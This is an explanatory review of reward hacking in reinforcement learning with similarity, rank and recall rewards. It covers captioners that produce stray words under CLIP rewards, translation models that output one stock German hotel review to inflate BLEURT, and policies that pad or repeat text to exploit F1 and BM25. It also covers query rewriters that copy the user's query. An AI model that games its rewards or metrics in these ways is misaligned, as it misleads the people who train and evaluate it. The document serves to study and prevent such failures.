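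Dessì and colleagues used the third reward for their main experiments, and it moved the captions away from stock phrases. Before training, the captioner described one picture as "digital art selected for the #", copying the style of web image captions. After training, it wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". On that dataset, the new captions also helped people pick out the right photograph better than the original human captions did.

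These results fit the explanation but don't isolate it, because the captioners and the query rewriter were also trained with different algorithms. Dessì and colleagues used REINFORCE, an older method, and subtracted a running average of past rewards, but did not divide by a group's standard deviation as GRPO does.

### How GRPO magnifies a small gain

Suppose four rewrites have cosines of 0.71, 0.72, 0.72 and 0.73 with the target. Their standard deviation is only about 0.007, so GRPO gives them advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If the best rewrite gained its extra 0.01 from the word "environment", the update reinforces that word as strongly as it would reinforce a real discovery.

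Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for reward hacking in image generation. They show that the size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of the group's scores, so it grows as the scores bunch together. When they trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev on scores from the model UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the pictures turned unnaturally dark. Training on another scorer, HPSv2, led to oversaturated colours, and the generator's score fell from 61.3 to 58.8 on a test of how well pictures match their prompts.

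Their remedy is to compare the pictures in a group two at a time and reward each picture with its win rate. Training this way gave a test result of 69.5, compared with 63.6 for training on UnifiedReward's scores. Some of that gain may come from the judge, because the pairwise comparisons used a different model, UnifiedReward-Think. Win rates can also magnify noise. If eight pictures are equally good and the judge picks winners at random, some will still have much higher win rates than others.

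Dividing by the standard deviation speeds up score inflation but doesn't cause it. Without the division, the rewrite that scored 0.73 would still have the highest advantage, and many small updates would still inflate scores.

Differences in rank are magnified too. Four rewrites that put the target at ranks 1, 1, 1 and 2 get advantages of about 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 and −1.7, the same as for ranks 1, 1, 1 and 500. But any difference in rank is a difference in what the search returns, whereas a difference of 0.01 in cosine may not be. Zhang and colleagues prove that rescaling their rank reward leaves the advantages unchanged, and they present this as a reason for its robustness. The same proof works for cosines, so it can't explain why ranks did better, but the cancellation of the shared mean can.

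### Between similarity and rank

Rank rewards give no extra credit for a better query that leaves every document in the same place. Some rewards avoid this while still depending on how candidates compare. *QueStER* (2025), a query rewriter for keyword search, uses a softened nDCG. It treats each document's score as uncertain, normally distributed around the value the search engine returned, and computes the expected nDCG. A relevant document that scores just below a competing one has a fair chance of ranking above it, but almost none if the gap is large. The policy therefore earns reward for narrowing the gap even before the two documents change places. As the assumed uncertainty shrinks to zero, the reward becomes ordinary nDCG.

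The chance of ranking ahead depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding the same amount to every score does not increase the policy's reward. The same is true of the logarithmic reward that Dessì and colleagues preferred, because the added amount cancels in the fraction.

Another option is to subtract similarity to wrong matches. *GRACE* (2025) rewards text for making a query and a relevant document more similar, and penalises similarity to irrelevant ones. A further term applies to the hardest distractor, a document from another training example that looks misleadingly similar.

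Hard negatives can also make a policy too specialised. Dessì and colleagues replaced 10 of the 99 random distractors in each training batch with the photographs most similar to the target. For a captioner trained on MS-COCO, this change raised accuracy on that dataset from 84.8% to 85.2% but lowered it on a different dataset from 83.6% to 82.0%. They suspect that the harder task led the captioner to overfit to quirks of the retriever.

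### Document rewrites and negative queries

DocOpt, the document rewriter from Uzan and colleagues, also uses a rank reward. For a proposed rewrite $\tilde d$ of a document, the reward is

$$r(\tilde d)=\frac{1}{|Q^+|}\sum_{q\in Q^+}\Delta\mathrm{nDCG@5}(q)+\frac{1}{|Q^-|}\sum_{q\in Q^-}\Delta\mathrm{nDCG@5}(q)$$

$Q^+$ contains queries that the document answers, $Q^-$ contains negative queries, which belong to other documents, and each $\Delta$ is the change in nDCG that the rewrite causes.

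The second sum matters because the argument about the shared mean works differently for documents. Padding a query with generic words moves it closer to every candidate, so the shared part doesn't change their order, but padding a document moves it closer to every query while the other documents stay where they are. The padded document therefore ranks higher, even for the queries it answers, and a rank reward based only on those queries would reinforce the padding.

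Suppose a padded rewrite lifts a document from second to first place for its own query, a gain of 0.37. If the rewrite also pushes the right answer to another query from first to second, the loss of 0.37 there cancels the gain.

The policy learns nothing from most randomly chosen negative queries, because the document is nowhere near the top five before or after the rewrite and the change is therefore zero. Uzan and colleagues instead used hard negatives, which are queries that the retriever is likely to match with the document by mistake. With five negative queries per document, the average nDCG on three sets of programming questions was 77.3 for hard negatives and 76.1 for random ones. It was 77.0 with one hard negative and 77.1 with ten.

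In the main experiments, the policy was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model for code and a 2-billion-parameter one for turning images of document pages into text. The researchers trained a separate policy for each dataset and retriever, using a fifth of the queries and 150 updates. The table gives nDCG at 5 on the remaining queries, averaged over the two kinds of task.

| Retriever | Original documents | Rewrites before training | Rewrites after training |
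|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.68 | 35.54 | 39.06 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 58.35 | 64.23 | 67.94 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 66.15 | 67.86 | 70.63 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 59.26 | 66.61 | 69.64 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 63.97 | 69.61 | 71.17 |
| Jina-ColBERT-V2 | 56.31 | 63.16 | 65.95 |

Training improved results with every retriever, but by only 1.6 to 3.7 points. For most retrievers, more of the improvement came from simply having a language model rewrite the documents than from training it to do so. The policy did learn something general, since only 21% of the test documents were relevant to any training query.

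The gains varied more on seven collections from BRIGHT, which total more than 500,000 documents. With the small Qwen encoder, average nDCG rose from 13.06 for the original documents to 14.63 for the trained rewrites. With OpenAI's small encoder, the average rose only from 16.47 to 16.70, and the score on psychology questions fell from 22.00 to 17.87. So rewarding rank doesn't guarantee better search results on new queries.

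Judging by their length, the trained model's rewrites don't appear to be padded. In one collection of data-science code, the original documents averaged 183 tokens, with a search quality of 61.2. The untrained model's rewrites averaged 382 tokens, with a search quality of 61.1. Training shortened the rewrites slightly, to 346 tokens, and improved the choice of content, raising search quality to 63.8.

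Much of what the policy learned was specific to the retriever used in training. On the page images, a policy trained with the small Qwen encoder beat untrained rewriting by 4.8 points when the same encoder did the search, by 1.4 with the larger Qwen encoder, and by 0.7 with OpenAI's larger encoder. With OpenAI's small encoder, it did 1.1 points worse than untrained rewriting. A policy trained with OpenAI's small encoder gained 4.3 points with that encoder and 1.5 with OpenAI's larger one, but lost 1.0 and 0.3 with the two Qwen encoders. Rewarding rank removes one way of gaining score without gaining relevance, but the policy still adapts to the peculiarities of the retriever that produces the ranks.

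### Why similarity failed for queries but not for documents

Uzan and colleagues also trained policies on similarity, again on the programming questions and with OpenAI's small encoder, and saw no collapse:

| Reward | Average nDCG at 5 |
|---|---|
| No training | 75.1 |
| Similarity to the document's own queries | 76.1 |
| Similarity, with negative queries | 76.4 |
| Rank for the document's own queries | 76.0 |
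| Rank, with negative queries | 77.3 |

Similarity was a useful reward here, and rank without negative queries was no better. But these differences are small. About half the gap between the two rank rewards comes from a dataset with 127 test queries, where moving the right answer for one query from outside the top five to first place raises its score by 0.8.

Zhang and colleagues trained the query rewriter for 1,500 to 2,500 updates, at least ten times as many as Uzan and colleagues used for the document rewriter. This difference could explain why the document rewriter did not collapse, but its learning rate was twenty times higher, so its policy may have moved about as far in a full run. The comparison of rewards used a reduced training budget, so search quality could still have fallen later. But it had risen by the end of training, whereas the query rewriter's results declined steadily.

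The prompts may also have contributed. Zhang and colleagues asked for "optimized English text for vector-based image search", which is close to a request for extra search terms. Uzan and colleagues told their policy to be concise and add nothing that the source didn't support, and the KL penalty discouraged it from moving away from the behaviour this prompt produced. The document policy also had more information, because a code snippet contains everything needed to describe it accurately, while a caption leaves out most of a photograph.

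The most important difference is probably whether the policy rewrites queries or documents. Padding that reaches every document about equally hardly changes the ranking, which may also have protected *RL-Index*, while padding in a query obscures the details that would have separated the candidates. This would also explain why rank alone had no advantage over similarity in the table, since the policy can gain reward from padding under either one when the reward includes only a document's own queries. There is thus good reason to switch from similarity to rank when training a query rewriter, but the switch may achieve little for a document rewriter unless the reward also includes negative queries.

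## Incoherent and padded text under reference-similarity rewards

Trainers usually reward captions, translations and explanations for their similarity to a reference, which may be the picture a caption describes or a text written by a person or a stronger model. A policy can raise this reward with text that no reader wants, either because the words don't form sentences or because there are too many of them.

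### Captions that lose their grammar

Around 2022, the standard way to train a captioning model was to have it imitate human captions and then reinforce captions with a high CIDEr score. CIDEr measures overlap in words and short phrases with several human captions of the same photograph. The resulting captions tended to name the most obvious object and leave out the details that distinguished the photograph from others. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) describes an alternative reward that needs no human captions. It is the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the photograph and the caption, multiplied by 2.5, with negative values set to zero.

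The captions from the model trained on CLIP had more detail, but they also contained incoherent text. For a photograph taken at an airport, the model trained on CIDEr wrote "a window of an airport with planes on the runway". The CLIP model's caption mentioned several rows of planes and some fog, then ended with "outside a terminal window motion position area motionn". Its caption for a picture of cyclists ended with "motion stance p".

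| Reward after imitation training | Overlap with human captions (CIDEr) | Searches with the right photograph first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 110.3 | 21.8% |
| CIDEr | 124.9 | 20.9% |
| CLIP | 11.2 | 42.5% |
| CLIP and grammar | 71.0 | 35.8% |

A low CIDEr score is weak evidence of bad writing, since a caption can lose points for true details that the human captions lack. The search results are also less impressive than they look. Searches using human captions ranked the right photograph first only 29.5% of the time, but the retriever was itself a CLIP model, so it probably misses the same flaws as the reward. The captions were intended both as keys for an image search engine and as descriptions for people with impaired sight, and one that ends in "motion stance p" may still work for search.

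CLIP gives such captions high scores because it is largely insensitive to word order. *Fluent and Accurate Image Captioning with a Self-Trained Reward Model* (Moratelli, Cornia et al., 2024) notes that studies of CLIP's embeddings have consistently found that it matches captions to pictures much as if each caption were a bag of words. Contrastive training is a likely reason. The wrong captions in a training batch belong to other pictures and mention other things, and they almost never include a scrambled version of the right caption, so the encoder can usually pick out the right one from its vocabulary alone.

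With such an encoder, repeating a word can even raise the similarity score. Suppose the encoder adds up one vector per word, with (1, 0) for "planes" and (0, 1) for "fog", and the photograph's embedding points along (2, 1) because the planes are more prominent. The caption "planes fog" adds up to (1, 1), which has a cosine of 0.95 with the photograph. "Planes planes fog" and "fog planes planes" both add up to (2, 1), which has a cosine of 1. CLIP's text encoder is more complicated than this, but insofar as it behaves like a bag of words, writing a word twice gives it more weight.

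To fix this, the researchers added a reward for grammar. They made faulty captions by randomly repeating, removing, inserting, swapping or shuffling words in human-written ones. Then they fine-tuned CLIP's text encoder, along with a small extra network, to estimate the probability that a caption was grammatical. The new reward was twice the CLIP score plus this probability. The stray words disappeared from the sample captions, and much of the lost overlap with human captions returned. In a test on 50 photographs, people preferred these captions 51.0% of the time and the captions from the CIDEr reward 30.8% of the time. The test left out captions from the plain CLIP reward, so it doesn't show how much readers would have minded the stray words.

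Moratelli and colleagues found that captions from a policy trained with a CLIP reward contained an average of 11.8 repeated words and 1.5 repeated four-word sequences, whereas captions from a policy trained with a CIDEr reward contained 1.4 repeated words. Some repetition is normal, since many captions use "a" more than once. The researchers' own method, Self-Cap, collects captions from policies already trained on CLIP-based scores and fine-tunes CLIP to match each photograph with its human caption instead of the collected ones. A new policy trained with the fine-tuned CLIP repeated 2.7 words per caption, and its CIDEr score was 72.0, compared with 3.1 for the policy trained with the original CLIP.

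Self-Cap uses mistakes that reinforcement learning produced as its negatives, rather than approximating them by random shuffling. These negatives can't include new mistakes made by the next policy, which may be why some excess repetition remained. CLIP-based rewards don't always cause these problems. Dessì and colleagues' captioner learned to make its photograph stand out among 100, and it wrote captions that people could use.

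### Translations that fit every reference

When the reference is itself a text, a reward can compare the two texts word by word. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, do this with an embedding for every token, which depends on the words around it. Suppose the reference has $K$ tokens and the policy's text has $L$, and let $s_{kl}$ be the cosine similarity between token $k$ of the reference and token $l$ of the policy's text. Then

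$$R=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max_{l}\,s_{kl},\qquad P=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\max_{k}\,s_{kl},\qquad F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The recall $R$ is the average similarity between each word of the reference and the most similar word in the policy's text. The precision $P$ is the same average with the two texts swapped, and $F$ combines $P$ and $R$.

BERTScore was designed to give credit for paraphrase. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", BLEU, which counts only exact matches, scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". BERTScore can match "consumers" with "people" and "imported" with "foreign". Across the outputs of 363 translation and captioning systems, its scores matched human ratings more closely than those of existing measures did.

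Those systems weren't trained to raise their BERTScore. A policy that is could exploit the formula, which lets several words in its output match the same word in the reference. If a translation repeats "cars" five times, every copy can match the single "cars" in the reference, so precision need not fall much. BLEU counts each word in the reference as matched at most once. The repeats would change the context and therefore the embeddings, so one has to test how much a policy could gain this way.

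BLEURT is a learned metric that also builds on BERT, but it takes the reference and the translation as input and outputs a single number. It was trained on human ratings and a large amount of machine-generated data. Its design doesn't require any word in the translation to match a word in the reference.

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, tested what happens when such metrics become rewards. They first trained translation models on human translations, in six directions between English and German, Chinese or Finnish. Then they fine-tuned the models on one metric at a time with minimum risk training, a close relative of reinforcement learning. The model proposes twelve translations of a sentence, and the update shifts probability toward those that score well. This table gives some of the changes for English to German, measured when the rewarded metric was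 at its highest:

| Metric used as the reward | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

When BLEURT was the reward, scores on every other metric collapsed. COMET is another learned metric, but it also takes the source sentence into account. A fall of more than 100% in COMET means its score turned negative. BARTScore is based on the probability that a language model assigns to a text.

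The model had stopped translating, and its most frequent output was a clumsy German hotel review that begins "Lage vom Hotel war grundsätzlich bestens" (roughly, "location of the hotel was basically excellent") and goes on to praise the staff. This text appeared 689 times in the outputs for 3,003 test sentences, and a version that differed by one capital letter appeared another 386 times, so the two made up more than a third of the output. The review scored 0.87 on BLEURT when the reference was "123", 0.90 when it was "a", and 0.83 when it was "May the sunshine always be with you."

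Cosine similarity would have limited this extreme form of score inflation. For a collection of reference embeddings of length 1 with mean $m$, the highest average cosine that any one text can have with all of them is $\|m\|$, and $\|m\|^2$ is the average cosine between pairs of references (counting each reference's cosine of 1 with itself, which hardly matters in a large collection). If the average between pairs is 0.25, no single text can average more than 0.5 with the references. If the references are all alike and the average is 0.81, a stock text could reach 0.9. A metric like BLEURT has no such limit, because it can output a high score for any pair of texts.

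Yan and colleagues trace the hotel review to the training data. Their English–German corpus contains many similar reviews, which makes such sentences easy for the translation model to produce, and they suspect that BLEURT's training data has a related bias. The collapse also depended on the target language. For translation into English, using BLEURT as the reward raised COMET scores for all three source languages, so a trainer who had tested BLEURT only on English output would have had good reason to trust it.

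BERTScore looks much safer in these experiments, but they barely tested it. It stopped improving after a few steps, with a gain of less than 1% for English to German, so we can't tell whether a policy that raised it much higher would have exploited the repeated-word gap. The COMET result is more informative because the score rose by 13% without a collapse. BLEU fell, but that may only mean that the translations used different words from the reference.

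A German–English translation model trained with BARTScore as its reward filled many of its outputs with repetitions of "Mallorca!". A recall version of BARTScore, which measures how probable the reference is given the translation, also failed. The researchers found universal suffixes, which are endings that could be added to a correct translation without lowering its score.

### When extra text earns reward

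A recall reward measures how much of the reference a text covers. Suppose the reference makes four points, and the policy's answer also makes four, three of which match. Recall and precision are both 3/4. If the policy adds sixteen guesses and one of them matches the missing point, recall rises to 1, but precision falls to 4/20. The longer answer gets a higher recall reward, even though a reader would have to pick the four good points out of twenty.

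F1, which combines precision and recall as BERTScore does, makes extra text costly. If an answer makes $n$ points, $m$ of them match, and the reference has $r$ points, then F1 is $2m/(n+r)$. The short answer scores 0.75 and the long one 0.33. But some guessing still pays. Adding a point that has probability $p$ of matching a new point in the reference raises the expected F1 if

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{n+r+1}>\frac{2m}{n+r},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{m}{n+r}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

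A guess raises the expected reward if its chance of being right is above 37.5% at an F1 of 0.75, or above 10% at an F1 of 0.2. A weak policy therefore gains from guesses that would lower a strong policy's reward.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*. They trained a model to critique two answers to a prompt and choose the better one. With only two options, a model can easily choose correctly for bad reasons, and even strong models gave flawed critiques with 20 to 30% of their correct choices. The researchers therefore added a reward for critiques that agreed with those of a human annotator. A language model, rather than an encoder, judged the agreement.

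Before training, they compared several ways to measure agreement on 49 critiques that they had labelled as sound or flawed. The most accurate was recall over all the human critiques, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, which classified 93.9% of them correctly. But when they used recall as the reward, the policy learned to write far too many critiques. This was a clear case of exploitation, since the reward went up while performance on benchmarks went down. A test on 49 existing critiques could hardly have predicted it, because the policy changed the number of critiques.

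Training with F1 as the measure worked for a while, but in long runs the model began to repeat identical critiques. Its responses became very long and the similarity reward kept rising, while its choices between the two answers got worse. Counting repeated critiques as separate matches would explain this. Suppose the human made two critiques and the model makes four, one of which matches. Precision is 1/4, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.33. If the model repeats the matching critique six more times, and the judge counts each copy as a match, precision becomes 7/10 and F1 rises to 0.58, above the 0.5 threshold for earning the reward.

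The researchers responded by telling the judge to check for repeated arguments first. With the final method, their 7-billion-parameter model averaged 64.8% across the benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same training without the critique reward.

Merging synonyms gives models another way to exploit F1. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to watch a short video and name the person's emotions in any words. To score a list, they mapped synonyms such as "happy" and "joyful" to one word, then grouped related emotions using five emotion wheels, which are charts that sort emotions into families. The reward was the F1 between the model's set and the reference set, averaged over the five wheels. A set contains each item only once, so adding a synonym doesn't lower the score, while a word from a new family may match the reference and raise it. The model learned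 to write long lists of emotion words, many of them redundant.

Lian and colleagues tried three penalties for lists longer than the reference. Each multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the number of words in the model's list, $n$, and in the reference, $r$:

| Penalty factor when $n>r$ | Factor for 6 words against 3 | Benchmark score | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 68.39 | Yes |
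| $\log r/\log n$ | 0.61 | 68.05 | No |
| $r/n$ | 0.50 | 67.79 | No |
| $1/(n-r+1)$ | 0.25 | 67.60 | No |

All three penalties put an end to the overlong lists at a small cost in score, though the strictest also made the reward deteriorate. (The logarithmic penalty is the mildest in this example, but it isn't always mild. When the reference has just one word, the factor is zero for any longer list.)

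The benchmark uses the same formula as the reward, so its score can't show the drawbacks of the long lists. The model with the overlong lists scored best of the four, but Lian and colleagues rejected it because its lists were slow to produce and hard to read. Results on other tests also suggest some harm. Reinforcement learning with the logarithmic penalty raised the benchmark score from 62.52 to 68.05, but the model got slightly worse at judging whether a speaker's attitude was positive or negative. The researchers attribute this partly to the model's habit of adding subtle shades of emotion where a plain label would have done.

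Would a cosine between whole texts discourage padding? To some extent it should, since irrelevant sentences tend to pull a text's embedding away from the reference. But that pull becomes an advantage if the reward is for being different. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, wanted a model to give varied answers to the same prompt. They sample several answers, embed them, and add a reward that grows with the volume the embeddings span. For two answers with a cosine of $c$, the diversity term is

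$$\log\det\begin{pmatrix}2&c\\c&2\end{pmatrix}=\log(4-c^2)$$

This is 1.16 when the cosine is 0.9 and 1.36 when it is 0.3. The researchers tried the method on GSM8K, a set of math word problems, with a second reward for a correct final answer. The policy learned to solve the problem first, which earned the correctness reward, and then add random or irrelevant text, which moved the embeddings apart. Once all the sampled answers to a problem are correct, only the diversity term still distinguishes them, so training can reinforce such additions even if each one adds little reward.

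A trainer might try to prevent this by requiring every response to have a high cosine similarity to the question. That should exclude gibberish, but probably not padding loosely related to the question, because cosine similarity measures whether two texts share a topic. For example, after solving a problem about the price of apples, the policy could add remarks about orchards, which would keep the response close to the question while still setting it apart from the other responses.

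Chen and colleagues instead replaced the check for a correct answer with a reward model, a network that rates the response as a whole. The diversity reward then did little harm to accuracy. The model solved 76.3% of the problems on the first attempt and 91.2% within ten attempts, compared with 76.8% and 87.9% for a model trained without the diversity reward. But when the researchers changed a constant in the formula to give diversity more weight on a set of general instructions, the average quality rating fell from 6.56 to 3.44.

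### Two runs reported as successes

Some training runs with embedding rewards have also had no reported problems. This is reassuring only if the evaluation would have detected any problems that occurred.

Pappone and colleagues, who rewarded explanations for their similarity to a tutor's, evaluated the results fairly well. Three outside judges compared explanations without knowing which model had written them, and looked for sound logic, clarity, completeness and focus. They would very likely have noticed stray words like those in the captions, or one stock explanation for every question.

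Padding would have been harder to catch. Pappone and colleagues mention that language-model judges tend to favour long answers, and a judge looking for completeness may credit extra material. Comparing explanations of equal length, or testing what students learn from them, would address this. The judges also compared finished models, so their ratings can't show whether the explanations were better halfway through the 1,000 training steps.

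Accuracy on the exam questions doesn't settle the matter. The model trained on similarity answered 58.1% correctly, up from 46.5% for the baseline, but models trained on word overlap or on a language model's judgment reached 58.0%. All of them also received a separate reward for the correct answer, which probably accounts for most of the gain. The Elo ratings are more informative. The model trained on a language model's judgment reached only 1481, compared with 1554 for the similarity reward, even though language models also did the final rating. The encoder was therefore a better source of reward here than the language model judge, and it took less compute.

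The second success is harder to assess. In *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025), a "parent" model, GPT-4o mini, writes a reference output for each prompt, and a much smaller "child", a version of GPT-2, learns to match it. The reward is the cosine similarity between the two outputs, raised to the fourth power, or zero if the cosine is negative. The five tasks were mixing colours, giving antonyms, naming a word's category, copying a sentence, and rewriting a happy sentence as a sad one. For comparison, Plashchinsky trained the same models with a reward of 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise.

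On every task, the similarity reward rose during training, while the all-or-nothing reward stayed near zero. This is good evidence that similarity gives a weak model something to learn from when correct outputs are too rare to reinforce. But it is poor evidence that the model learned the tasks, because the average reward would also have risen if the policy had been exploiting it, and the only other results are the policy's entropy (how unpredictable its choice of words is) and the KL divergence.

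In the copying task, the reward settled between about 0.6 and 0.8, which Plashchinsky takes as a sign that the model had learned a robust copying strategy. But an exact copy has a cosine similarity of 1 and earns a reward of 1, so many of the outputs can't have been exact. The policy's entropy was also high at the end, whereas a model that copies reliably should be nearly certain of each next word. Both results would fit a model that copies the sentence and then rambles, or one that writes something only similar to it.

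When the task was to turn happy sentences into sad ones, the reward jumped to about 0.4 and stayed there, while the entropy fell almost to zero. A reward of 0.4 corresponds to a cosine of about 0.8. By the limit given above, a single gloomy sentence, given in answer to every prompt, could average 0.8 if the parent's sad sentences had an average cosine of about 0.64 with one another. That is conceivable for short first-person sentences with the same mood, and anyone with the parent's outputs could check it. The low entropy means that the policy nearly always gives the same answer to the same prompt, but it could still give different answers to different prompts. Plashchinsky lists generic or templated responses among the ways to exploit the reward.

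A better test would have been to check the outputs of the models trained on similarity with the correctness programs that the comparison runs already used as rewards. This would have given the share of correct antonyms and exact copies. For the sad sentences, where many different answers are good, someone would also have had to read a sample. Plashchinsky did not keep the trained models but released the code and prompts, so another researcher could repeat the runs and do these checks.

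## What policies learn from rank and recall rewards

A policy that writes search queries can be rewarded based on the search results, with no reference text to match. Policies trained this way have learned to repeat words, copy the user's question, include a guessed answer in the query, and imitate the documents they are trying to find. The searches mostly improved, though some of these habits look odd.

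### Recall on PubMed

Jiang and colleagues trained their policy on requests drawn from systematic reviews in medicine. Each request names a group of patients, a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. The policy turned it into a query with ANDs, ORs and brackets, and the reward depended on recall within PubMed's first 3,000 results:

| Recall | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.70 or more | 5.0 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 4.0 |
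| 0.40 to 0.50 | 3.0 |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | 1.0 |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.1 |
| Below 0.05 | −3.5 |

Training raised average recall from 6.59% to 65.07%. The best earlier system reached 24.68%, though it was more than twice as large and had been trained to imitate queries from GPT-4o and human annotators. On ClinicalTrials.gov, a register of medical trials, the new policy reached 63.18%, compared with 32.11% for the earlier system. These figures measure recall directly, so the policy clearly didn't raise its tiered reward at the expense of recall over the whole run.

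The tiers still leave room for exploitation. A search with a recall of 0.95 earns no more than one with 0.70. For example, one request, about giving desmopressin around the time of surgery, has 27 relevant papers, and finding 19 of them earns the full 5.0. The tiers can even favour a policy with lower recall. Suppose one policy always finds 70% of the relevant papers, while another finds all of them half the time and 50% of them the other half. The second has a higher average recall, 75%, but earns an average of 4.5, while the first earns 5. A change from the second policy to the first would be exploitation. Checking whether this happened late in training would require the spread of recall across requests, but Jiang and colleagues report only averages.

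Recall also doesn't penalize irrelevant results. Another request, about pain relief after childbirth, has three relevant papers. A query that returns them along with 2,997 irrelevant ones gets the same reward as one that returns only those three. A team writing a systematic review might accept that, since missing a study is worse for them than reading too many abstracts, but a doctor who wants a quick answer would not.

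The cutoff at 3,000 does discourage very vague queries. Joining the four parts of the desmopressin request with OR gave a recall of zero, probably because so many papers matched that the relevant ones fell outside the cutoff. The trained policy's query was much narrower, requiring DDAVP (another name for the drug), at least one of four related terms, and "Randomized Controlled Trial". The reward still permits queries that return many irrelevant papers. This single example doesn't show the policy writing such a query, but Jiang and colleagues don't report how many results its queries usually returned.

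The request hadn't mentioned randomised trials, but adding that condition is likely to raise the reward. The papers labelled relevant are the ones that systematic reviews cited, and reviews of treatments often accept only randomised trials. The condition probably also helps people writing new reviews. It would make the search worse for someone looking for case reports of a rare side effect, but labels taken from reviews would mostly not reflect that.

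### Credit for near misses

The tiers give a policy something to learn from while most of its queries still fail. Soft nDCG, the reward in *QueStER*, does the same without steps. Under it, the chance that document $i$ ranks ahead of document $j$ is

$$p(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\nu}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the documents' BM25 scores and $\nu$ sets how uncertain the scores are. With $\nu$ at 0.5, a relevant document one point behind a competitor has a 12% chance of ranking ahead of it. A query that halves the gap raises the chance to 27%, and the reward rises with it.

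Training on soft nDCG worked only slightly better than training on ordinary nDCG. Over 15 datasets, average nDCG at 10 was 40.2 for users' own queries, 45.1 after training on ordinary nDCG and 45.5 after training on soft nDCG. Better labels helped more. Many training queries have only one document marked relevant, based on what people clicked. If none of the sampled queries retrieves that document, they all receive zero reward, even with soft nDCG. The researchers therefore had a cross-encoder, a model that reads a query and a document together, grade more documents for relevance. Without those grades, the averages were 44.3 for ordinary nDCG and 44.2 for soft nDCG.

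### Repeated words

In one of their PubMed runs, Jiang and colleagues had the model write its query without reasoning first. Long queries earned rewards early on, and by step 600 the policy was repeating "ovarian atrophy" over and over. Testing it took about ten and a half hours instead of one, so the researchers stopped the run early. Its recall was still 51.90%, more than twice the previous best system's. The policy did worse than the one that reasoned first, but nothing suggests that its recall fell as its reward rose.

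Repetition can also help, because BM25 software usually counts a query word each time it appears, which gives repeated words more weight. In one fact-checking search, the claim "Ron Dennis is unemployed" retrieved pages about unemployment but missed the page about Dennis, a former head of the McLaren racing team. GPT-4o made the query worse by listing nine phrases for being out of work. The trained policy wrote that Dennis is a person and employed, or a person and unemployed. This statement is logically empty, but it contains his name four times and each word about work only once. His page ranked first, and nDCG rose from 0 to 1.

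The policy in *QueStER* went further. Its prompt asked for unique single-word keywords, but for the query "veggie chicken" it wrote a string of phrases containing "chicken" twelve times and "veggie" five times. The reward measured only the ranking, so it didn't penalize the policy for ignoring the instruction. Some of the phrases, such as "chicken stuffed with vegetables", describe a chicken dish rather than a meat substitute. Even so, average nDCG rose from 32.2 to 36.0 on NFCorpus, the collection of nutrition and medical texts that the query came from. The run had no KL penalty. Adding one, which keeps the policy closer to normal text, lowered the average over all 15 datasets from 45.5 to 43.5 or 41.0, depending on the penalty's weight.

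Some of the gains from training with BM25 may be smaller than they look. Jiang and colleagues report much lower scores for plain BM25 than *QueStER* does on datasets of the same name:

| nDCG at 10 | Plain BM25 (Jiang and colleagues) | Their trained policy with BM25 | Plain BM25 (*QueStER*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFCorpus | 14.7 | 34.0 | 32.2 |
| FEVER | 44.2 | 66.4 | 65.1 |
| HotpotQA | 61.1 | 63.1 | 63.3 |
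| SciFact | 57.3 | 64.6 | 67.9 |

The likely cause is a difference in how the two teams indexed the documents or configured BM25. If so, much of the policy's learning on NFCorpus and FEVER may have gone into compensating for a weak search set-up. The searches did improve, so this isn't exploitation, but a better configuration might have achieved nearly as much without any training. The comparison doesn't affect the PubMed results, which came from the public search engine.

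### Copying the user's query

The easiest way for a policy to write a query is to copy the one in its prompt, which Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call reward hacking in *SAGE*. They retrained Jiang and colleagues' method using a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters and the encoder BGE, and found that it had a strong tendency to return the user's query unchanged. On HotpotQA, whose questions each require two documents, nDCG at 10 was 0.6633 for the original queries and 0.6681 for the retrained policy. On NFCorpus, the scores were 0.3677 and 0.3676.

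Part of the explanation is that BGE's own training data included questions from HotpotQA, so the original wording does well and even a sensible change can lower the score. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, their policy copied the question "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" and scored 0.88. GPT-4o rewrote the question as a list of terms about birth dates and ages, and scored zero.

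Wang and colleagues tried to stop the copying in two ways. They subtracted a penalty from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input, giving its size as 0.05 in one place and 0.02 in another. They also rewrote the prompt to encourage the policy to explore. It now offered five strategies, such as identifying an ambiguous person more fully or breaking a question into parts. On HotpotQA, the two changes had different effects:

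| Training condition | nDCG at 10 | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt says to keep the query if no better one is found | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt encourages exploration | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Same prompt, with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounts for all of the improvement. The penalty removed most of the remaining copying, but search got no better and perhaps slightly worse. We would expect this if some queries are already as good as the policy can make them. With a penalty of 0.05, a rewrite that lowers nDCG by 0.04 gets a higher reward than leaving the query unchanged, so the penalty encourages some harmful changes.

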